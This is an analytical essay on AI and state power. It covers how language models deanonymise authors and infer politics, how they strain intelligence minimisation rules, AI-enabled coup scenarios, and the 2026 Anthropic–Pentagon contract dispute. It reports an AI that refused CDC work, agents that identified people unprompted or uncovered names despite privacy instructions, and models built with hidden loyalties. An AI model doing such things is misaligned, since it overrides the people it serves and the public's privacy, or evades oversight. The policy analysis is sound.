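Newer models can sometimes identify an author without the web or a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer in 55 percent of about 15,000 confidential reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. It also gave the correct username for 31 percent of the recent Reddit comments it was shown. These texts were either private or newer than the model's training data,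 so it could not simply have memorised who wrote them.

Accuracy on Reddit varied widely with how much a person had posted. Fable 5.2 was right 69 percent of the time for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, and 2 percent of the time for users with none. The model needs to have been trained on a lot of someone's writing. People who write little in public are therefore fairly safe from this method, but not journalists, academics and campaigners, who write a lot in public and whom a government is more likely to want to identify. Even if someone writes little in public, an agency that has their old emails could compare them with an anonymous text.

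The model's confidence estimates make the method more useful to an investigator. On the public texts, Fable 5.2's answers were correct 87 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 25 percent. Only 0.3 percent of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80 percent or more.

Models can also estimate political views from writing about other things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, using 3,511 members of a debating website who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats and about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from the users' popularity in a partisan forum. The researchers gave the models each person's posts on subjects such as religion, health and music, and had them guess a party from each text and rate their confidence. They then took a majority vote among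 the most confident guesses about each person.

They scored the results with F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of people in each party that it finds. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. On non-political texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 for the debaters and 0.80 for the Reddit users. Party was easier to guess from texts about religion than from texts about sport or fashion. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

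But the test was easier than most real cases. Half the people belonged to each party, nobody was undecided, and the Reddit users were committed enough to win approval from fellow partisans. In many American states, party registration is already a public record. Just Security raises the more worrying possibility that an analyst will ask a model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against ICE. The model would probably produce a list of names for either question, though neither has an agreed right answer to check the list against. Lee and colleagues' experiment does not show that a model would answer such questions well.

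### What happens to the rules on intelligence data

In Just Security, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that language models weaken the minimisation rules for Americans' data, and can do so even if officials follow the rules as written. Her argument covers masking, searches and retention, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

Intelligence agencies mask Americans' names in their reports, and an official who wants a name has to file a request, which leaves a record. An AI model that reads several reports might work out the name from other details without leaving that record.

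In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write interview transcripts based on 822 real people who had described their work publicly on Reddit, and removed direct identifiers such as names. AI agents with web search then tried to identify the people. The researchers took 143 transcripts in which at least one agent had identified the person and used standard software to mask the remaining names, such as those of places and organisations. At least one of twelve agent set-ups still identified the person in 85 percent of these transcripts. Average accuracy fell only from 75 to 62 percent, because a job, a project and a date can together identify someone without any names.

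The success rate on real intelligence reports could be much lower, because these people had all put their details online and the reports probably contain less biographical detail than an interview about someone's career. But an agency's model could check its guesses against phone records and private emails as well as the web.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents received an anonymised record, a second source with overlapping clues, and an ordinary analytical task. Claude 4.5 linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task didn't ask it to identify anyone. The test was small and artificial, but it supports the part of Patel's argument that a rule about requests seems least able to address.

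The strictest controls on Section 702 data apply when someone searches with an American's identifier, such as an email address. If an analyst asks a model who is organising a demonstration, the analyst has typed no identifier, but the answer may be an American whose messages never use the word "demonstration". The question would probably still count as a search under the law and need a foreign-intelligence purpose, but it might escape the approval and the yearly count that apply to searches for Americans. The unlogged filter in one FBI system had already allowed something similar without AI, and models would widen this gap.

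The gap should be easier to close than the one in masking. An auditor can learn more about an analyst's purpose from a logged question such as "Who is organising the demonstration?" than from a logged email address alone. Congress or the surveillance court could apply the rules for searches whenever a model returns information about an American, whatever the analyst typed. For that to work, the system would also have to log the model's own searches, since an agent may run dozens to answer one question.

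Patel's point about retention rests on reasoning alone. To keep unreviewed messages beyond the usual five years, an agency needs a senior official to state in writing that they meet a foreign-intelligence need. A model could draft huge numbers of these statements. An official signing 100,000 of them in an eight-hour day would have less than a third of a second for each. But the official could refuse to sign, and Congress could limit the number of exceptions. The same model could also find Americans' messages so that the agency can delete them early, and could produce the missing estimate of how many the NSA holds.

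Patel also expects AI to help the NSA choose more foreign targets, which would mean collecting messages from more of the Americans who write to them. The number of targets was already rising, and the published figures don't show whether AI contributed. She does not cite a case in which an agency has used a model to get round the rules. If the surveillance court has examined the question, its analysis is classified. The experiments show that the capability exists, but its use on Americans' intercepted messages remains a forecast.

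### Orders that South Korean officers did not carry out

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them, and those people sometimes refuse. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He said he was protecting the country from North Korean communists and "anti-state forces", by which he largely meant the opposition that controlled parliament. Special forces, who train to fight North Korea, flew to the National Assembly by helicopter to stop its members from voting the decree down.

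Kwak Jong-keun, the commander of the special forces, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he thought the order was unlawful and that he did not carry it out. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the unit that defends the capital, testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said that a general had read him a list of politicians to locate and that he did not help. Yoon denies ordering anyone to remove members of parliament.

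About 190 of the 300 members got into the chamber, some by climbing walls, and around one in the morning they voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it partly credited citizens who had resisted and soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

This was half-hearted obedience more than mutiny. Several senior commanders cooperated with Yoon, and the troops did fly in, some breaking windows to enter the building. But enough people were slow, confused or unwilling that the members had time to vote. A machine that tracks phones could have located the politicians without Hong's help, and armed robots would have cleared the chamber unless someone had trained them to refuse.

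Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard too. In May 1980 South Korean paratroopers obeyed a military government's orders to crush an uprising in Gwangju and killed well over a hundred people. Many Koreans remembered Gwangju in 2024, which may be one reason the troops hesitated that year. Nobody can say in advance whether a particular unit will obey an order like Yoon's, and that uncertainty can deter a ruler from giving one.

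### Three ways to do without supporters

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They name three developments that would make such a coup more likely: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful systems.

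Defence programmes are the most obvious source of machines whose ultimate loyalty is left unsettled. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads an army to buy robots to replace soldiers. Because the president is commander-in-chief, it seems natural that the robots should obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never specify which takes priority. This may cause little trouble in a foreign war, where the law and the president's orders usually agree. But if he illegally sends the robots to parliament, the outcome depends on which they follow.

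Armies today design their AI systems to follow instructions and leave human operators to judge whether an order is lawful. This is sensible as long as the operators are there, but if a later version of the system follows instructions without them, nobody is left to make that judgement. This would matter even if only part of the army used such systems, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

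A hidden loyalty would more likely start inside an AI company. Its chief executive could order AI systems that already do the work of engineers to build a secret allegiance into the next model, which could then pass it on to its successors. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a purpose until a particular signal appears, but Forethought considered those deceptions basic and easy to detect. The defence programme would put the compromised model in charge of weapons. It would add to the danger if it relied on a single supplier or kept the project so secret that few outsiders could inspect it. A careful programme could also reduce the danger, because a military buyer can demand more testing than an ordinary customer.

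Military secrecy almost automatically brings the third development, exclusive access. An army with a model that can plan cyberattacks or design weapons will not share it with the opposition, the courts or most legislators. A president could then have better advice than anyone trying to restrain him, including advice on how to get obedient machines into the army. The same problem can arise without a defence programme if a company keeps its best model for a few executives.

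A coup with military robots would meet the strict definition of a boomerang more clearly than most surveillance by language model. The state would have built the robots for use against foreign enemies, they would pass to domestic use in few steps, and no city would have bought an army of them for its police. But such a coup is a forecast about technology that does not exist yet. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that all three risks depended on AI much more advanced than the systems available then. Language models have improved greatly since, but no army has replaced its infantry with robots.

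The forecast also assumes that armies will fail to prevent a danger they understand well. Generals do not want to lose their command to a president's machines, and a president could be removed by machines that generals control. Both therefore have reasons to support Forethought's proposals that armies buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it for a coup. The worrying exception is a war or severe crisis, when each side might accept a flawed system because waiting seems more dangerous.

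### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence even where elections are a sham. If AI does most of the work, governments lose less by ignoring people.

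In this account, the public has influence through the security forces in two ways. A government has to avoid mistreating its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because the security forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual members and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both kinds of influence, and better surveillance may let the state stop a protest before it becomes large enough to matter. Each step can look reasonable by itself. For example, a police chief buys a system that predicts unrest, an army replaces hard-to-recruit guards with machines, and crime may even fall.

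Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and often give them little say. The comparison is helpful but does not show that the result is inevitable. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong courts and parties before the money arrived. Already strong institutions might survive automation too. But Norway still needed its citizens to run the police, army and tax office, so it is not a complete test.

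Gradual disempowerment is harder to detect and to disprove than a coup, because there would be no single moment when soldiers had to decide whether to obey orders. Researchers could still look for early signs, such as a fall in the share of police decisions that a person has real authority to reject, or in the number of people a government would need to keep order during a general strike. Without such measurements, supporters of the theory could interpret almost any government use of AI as confirmation.

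### Audits, refusals and errors

One reply to these fears is that machines can leave better records than people. Kwak and Yoon disagree about a telephone call, but a military AI system could record every order, who gave it and what followed. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), AI might make institutions sturdier by improving record-keeping and reducing corruption, depending on whether it adds to human oversight or replaces it. The FBI's experience supports the hopeful view, because its searches for Americans became fewer and better once it had to justify them and outside auditors read the logs.

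But an audit has to cover more than the final answer. Wen and Li told their agents to protect privacy and not to identify anyone. Among the cases in which an agent then withheld the person's name, it had already found the name during its searches in 37 percent, and it still described the person's distinguishing details in 58 percent. An auditor who read only the answers would have missed most of this. Logs are also useless against a ruler who controls the auditors, and during a coup, auditors might read them too late.

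Companies can also train models to refuse. A machine's refusal could in some ways be more dependable than a soldier's, because threats to family or offers of promotion can sway a soldier but not a machine. But present models rarely refuse to identify people. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the two Claude models refused most often but still declined less than 2 percent of the texts.

Written instructions helped more in Wen and Li's experiment, where the privacy instruction cut average accuracy from 75 to 22 percent. The effect varied widely between systems. Two stopped naming people correctly altogether, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named them correctly slightly more often than before. An instruction is also weak protection against the government, because the government is the customer and can usually rewrite it.

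Refusals trained into a model are harder to remove, but a military customer may get a different model than the public does. Under the "constitution" that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, they should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company has confirmed that this document does not govern the models it deploys to the Defense Department. Those models may have other safeguards, but outsiders cannot assume that the published ones apply.

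Even well-trained machines would differ from soldiers because they would be copies. If a plot needs ten officers who decide independently, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent (0.8^10). Ten robots running the same model, with the same 80 percent chance, would probably all obey or all refuse, so the plot's chance of success would be close to 80 percent. Real officers are less independent, since they watch one another and one refusal can encourage the next. But a plotter can also privately test different wordings of an order on a copy of the model, while a president who sounds out ten generals risks arrest.

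The same arithmetic makes reliable refusal very valuable. If designers could make one model refuse unlawful orders 99.9 percent of the time, every robot running it would be safer than almost any human unit. This would be hard because the model would have to recognise an illegal order that an adviser had written to look legal, and because in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree about who is in the right.

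Errors protect people from some uses of AI more than others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one American in 100,000 is planning political violence, and that a model flags 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a population of 340 million, it would flag about 3,000 planners and 3.4 million innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people flagged would be planners. No police force could investigate them all. The model would also be hard to improve because, as Just Security explains, when a flagged person never attacks anyone, nobody knows whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

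This is a strong argument against trusting AI to find rare terrorists, but it does little to allay the fear of political repression. Critics of a government are common and often open about their views, so even a model that isn't very accurate can find many of them. A ruler who wants to frighten people may not mind if some targets are innocent. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as merging databases and relying too much on automation, do not necessarily need accurate or advanced AI.

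The remaining objection is that restraint could put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals show none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how an arms race pushes commanders to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper systems, until keeping people in charge looks irresponsible. This pressure applies much more to weapons than to surveillance at home. A ban on using AI to search citizens' messages for their political views would barely weaken an army against a foreign one.

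A weapon that can refuse orders is a harder case. An enemy could try to trigger refusals, for instance by making a military target look like a hospital, and a commander may not want to depend on a machine that might stop during a battle. One compromise would be to make the weapon refuse much more readily on the country's own territory than abroad. It would then need a reliable system for detecting where it was and identifying whom it faced, and anyone sending it against parliament would have a strong reason to tamper with that system.

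## Usage limits in AI contracts: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells an AI model to an army can forbid certain uses in the contract. Anthropic did this when it supplied Claude to the Pentagon, and the dispute that followed in 2026 is the main test so far of whether a supplier can keep a military's use of its AI model within agreed limits. One of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow was mass surveillance of Americans. If it could have enforced that ban, it would have blocked one way a military tool can come to be used on people at home.

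### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on other companies' platforms. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

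Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out cyberattacks and collect some kinds of intelligence. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision.

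In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal. It told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. The dispute then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services |
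| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the clause |
| 27 February | Donald Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI signs a deal for classified networks |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the government's measures |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces classified deals with Anthropic's competitors |
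| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation, made under a different law |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused the clause, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

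The last obstacle reportedly concerned data about Americans that the Pentagon buys or otherwise acquires in bulk. The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse this data, which could include people's movements and card payments. In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. Since the Pentagon does not count buying such data as mass domestic surveillance, it could have promised not to carry out such surveillance and still searched the data with Claude. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that the Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's language on surveillance and autonomy, so the two sides may have been closer than their public statements implied.

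Hegseth went well beyond cancelling a contract when he announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that government lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, his negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

The Pentagon soon had several alternatives to Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists the companies in the May announcement as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI) and the start-up Reflection AI. Oracle brought the total to eight.

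### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's first designation relied on a law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert such a system. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Congress was worried about hidden acts such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote the four-page assessment after Hegseth had announced the result.

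Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael had said in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

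Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or to accept any limit on how it uses a model. She wrote, and both sides agreed, that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendor. She did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether existing law prevents mass surveillance. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it well enough. Guariglia, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, raises another open question in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia 2026): whether a company's decisions about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. If they are not, a supplier that the Pentagon excluded only over its terms, with no sign of anger at its statements, would have a much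 weaker case than Anthropic had.

The second designation used a 2018 supply chain law, which refers to sabotage by "any person" rather than by an adversary. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the majority's main reasons was that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Lin had found the opposite on largely the same facts.

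The D.C. Circuit's majority worried that a heavily restricted model might stop working during a military operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion calling this a "deeply sobering prospect". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the OpenAI and Google models the Pentagon had just bought, so it is a reason for caution about every supplier and cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

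Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced an answer by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

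For now the second designation stands, and the military is moving on without Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was replacing Claude in classified work with other companies' models, some of them tuned for military use. If the Pentagon kept to the October schedule, Claude has had no part in its classified work since the autumn. The government as a whole has not broken with Anthropic as completely. Lin cites news reports from the spring that the NSA, itself part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

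### What "domestic", "intentional" and "surveillance" cover

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed in July 2025. All four agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief officials on new models and to run simulated crises with them. The article quotes no clause that limits what the Pentagon may do, so comparing the limits requires court papers, company statements and press reports.

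Court papers describe Anthropic's ban as covering "mass surveillance of Americans". According to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose but said it would install its own technical guardrails. The contract language that OpenAI first published ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording would have banned very little, because even the NSA's programmes operate under some constraints.

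After criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter wording in early March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence extends this ban to deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought. Altman also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use the system without a further change to the contract, a purpose limitation that requires new approval for a new use.

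Google's terms are weaker, if an April report by the technology news site The Information is right. It quoted a clause under which Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and one could read the oversight condition as permitting mass surveillance if somebody supervises it. The Information also reported that the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

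Small differences in wording can decide whether a ban covers a particular use. These are plausible readings of Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, not rulings by any court:

| Use of the model | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI's wording of March |
|---|---|---|
| Search bought location records of a million Americans | Barred, unless "surveillance" excludes data the government bought | Barred, because the wording mentions bought data |
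| Summarise a foreign official's emails, including some from Americans | Allowed as foreign intelligence | Allowed, because nobody set out to watch the Americans |
| Track one American protest organiser | Probably allowed, because one person is not "mass" | Barred, unless the ban covers only illegal tracking |
| Read the messages of 100,000 foreign students in the United States | Probably allowed, because they are not Americans | Allowed, because they are not US persons or nationals |

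"Domestic" could refer to where the person is, where the agency collects the data or why it wants the data. If the American student in Ohio emails a journalist in Istanbul, the NSA would describe her email as part of its foreign intelligence collection, so officials could have a model read it without regarding this as domestic surveillance. Anthropic's phrase avoids this problem by describing the people watched instead of the place.

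The word "intentionally" leaves room for incidental collection. In 1973, the NSA's director excused the watch-list messages as incidental collection. An AI model makes this excuse more plausible because an analyst can ask a general question and receive a list of Americans without typing any of their names.

The argument over bulk data centred on the meaning of "surveillance". If it means only collecting information, an agency can freely analyse data it already holds. If it includes analysis, the ban covers the work that AI has made easy. OpenAI's added sentence comes closer to this second meaning than anything publicly known about Google's terms. "Mass" is also vague. The NSA's civil disturbance watch list named about 1,200 Americans, and a lawyer could argue that this was too few to be "mass" surveillance.

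OpenAI's March wording also begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". The Pentagon could read this as banning only surveillance that is already illegal, which would leave OpenAI with little more than the "any lawful use" clause. Field (2026) argued in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* that the law does not protect Americans in the way Altman claimed. OpenAI has said that its agreement refers to the law as it stood at signing, so later, looser rules would not apply. That protection is useful, but it would also preserve any gaps the law had in February 2026.

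The limits on weapons depend on similar choices. The text OpenAI published forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore narrow the ban by changing its policy, unless the policy is frozen too. Altman said that the Pentagon had agreed to "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon even if it selected its target without human approval.

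Each of these contracts also binds only the customer that signed it. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government through its purchasing agency. A ban in the Pentagon's contract would not apply to ICE if it used the same model under separate terms, so a supplier has to negotiate its limits again with each new customer.

### Who should set the limits

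The Pentagon's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but cannot remove the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this view, writing that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". If one supplier can object to mass surveillance, another might object to defending a particular ally. In 2022, Elon Musk, a private citizen, made this kind of decision about another country's war when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet.

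Some of the industry's critics share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that private corporations should not make wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility. The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to its bans. No commander would want to depend on the company answering a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

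The Pentagon also says the bans are unnecessary. Its spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose. In this view, Anthropic was asking the government to sign a promise to obey the law and to let a private company judge whether it had.

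Anthropic replies that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The falling price of reading messages supports his argument, because the expense used to restrain the government even where the law did not. The clearest gap in the law concerns data the government buys, whose legal status the Supreme Court has not settled.

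The Section 215 phone records programme illustrates a more general objection to the Pentagon's position. The surveillance court approved the programme for nine years before an appeals court found it unlawful. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government could have run a model over those records throughout that period and sincerely believed it was complying with the contract. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would at least have given the supplier grounds to object, if it had known about this use.

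Anthropic also claims some technical authority. It argued that Claude could not carry out autonomous killing reliably, and a company that has trained and tested a model knows things about its failures that a general does not. This expertise supports the weapons ban better than the surveillance ban. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than an analyst intended, but his deeper objection was that surveillance would harm democracy even if the model worked perfectly.

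The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make military policy. But it had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. A company can decline to sell its product for a particular use without taking command of the military. The Pentagon's claim that existing law is enough is much weaker, because the law still permits many of the uses that worried Anthropic. Congress could decide whether the law should permit them through public debate and a vote, which neither the company nor the Pentagon can offer.

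### Enforcing a contract on a classified network

Even if the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would have had no technical means of enforcing them, which is why Lin's order calls them "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. An analyst could therefore ask Claude to rank Americans by their politics every day for a year, and Anthropic would get no warning and have no records to examine afterwards.

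According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Wall Street Journal had reported in March that the military was still using Anthropic's AI in the war with Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth banned it.

Even a company that learned of a breach through a leak would struggle to win in court. In a 2011 dispute between the Pentagon and two contractors over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides roughly where they had stood before the lawsuit, because a trial of the contractors' defence would have exposed military secrets. Anthropic's position was weaker still because it often sold through partners. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to its policy, so Anthropic might have had to complain to them first. The people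 under surveillance could not rely on the contract because they had not signed it.

Refusals trained into a model remain when it is moved to a classified network, but they can be imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, which was not designed for its work, and Anthropic and its partners helped fix the problem. A model that cannot reliably recognise a public health agency may also miss an illegal search that an analyst describes in bland language.

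Refusals also create a legal difficulty. Lin rejected the sabotage theory partly because Anthropic had no control over a model after delivery, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation partly because Claude could refuse tasks. If the circuit court's reasoning stands, a company that makes its limits harder to evade will give the Pentagon a better reason to exclude it.

OpenAI claims to have found a middle way by relying on its own safeguards and staff rather than a written ban alone. Its February contract lets it send engineers to military commands to help them use the system, and includes a "System Oversight" section. The engineers might notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen, but their job is to make the product work, and they need the military's permission to be there. The government redacted the entire oversight section, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI may inspect.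 The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government has not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, so its absence proves little.

Another document raises doubts about how long a supplier's safeguards will last. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of an OpenAI contract that promised models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI says this version was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Both may well be right, but even a rejected draft is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. The corresponding section of the contract for classified networks has the same heading, but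 the government blacked out everything beneath it.

### How quickly the Pentagon could replace Anthropic

A supplier's last resort is to leave, but this gives it leverage only if the customer cannot easily replace it. The Pentagon had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and three other companies in July 2025, so it already had alternatives, and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors knew they would have to accept it.

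Trump gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, and officials were still finishing the move in September. Anthropic had some bargaining power during that time, which may be why Michael kept negotiating after the designation. The next supplier to object will have less, because by then the Pentagon will have several models running side by side and much more practice at switching between them.

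The government made refusal expensive as well as ineffective. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers later described the first designation much more narrowly. They told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with questions and worries about working with it, and other AI companies had seen the government penalize a company for refusing.

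Suppliers would have more power if they all insisted on the same limits. Altman told the Pentagon that it should not label Anthropic a risk and that OpenAI did not want its technology used for mass surveillance or with autonomous weapons either, but OpenAI signed a contract with it anyway. Competitors that agreed on terms in advance might face antitrust complaints. Eight companies are already on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it would need only one or two of them to drop the shared limits.

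## Laws and technical controls that tie AI to an approved purpose

Anthropic could not enforce its contract on the Pentagon's classified networks, but laws and technical controls can bind the agency itself. Both are meant to enforce purpose limitation, which bars officials from using data or a tool for a new purpose without new approval. European data protection law, for example, lets organisations collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes".

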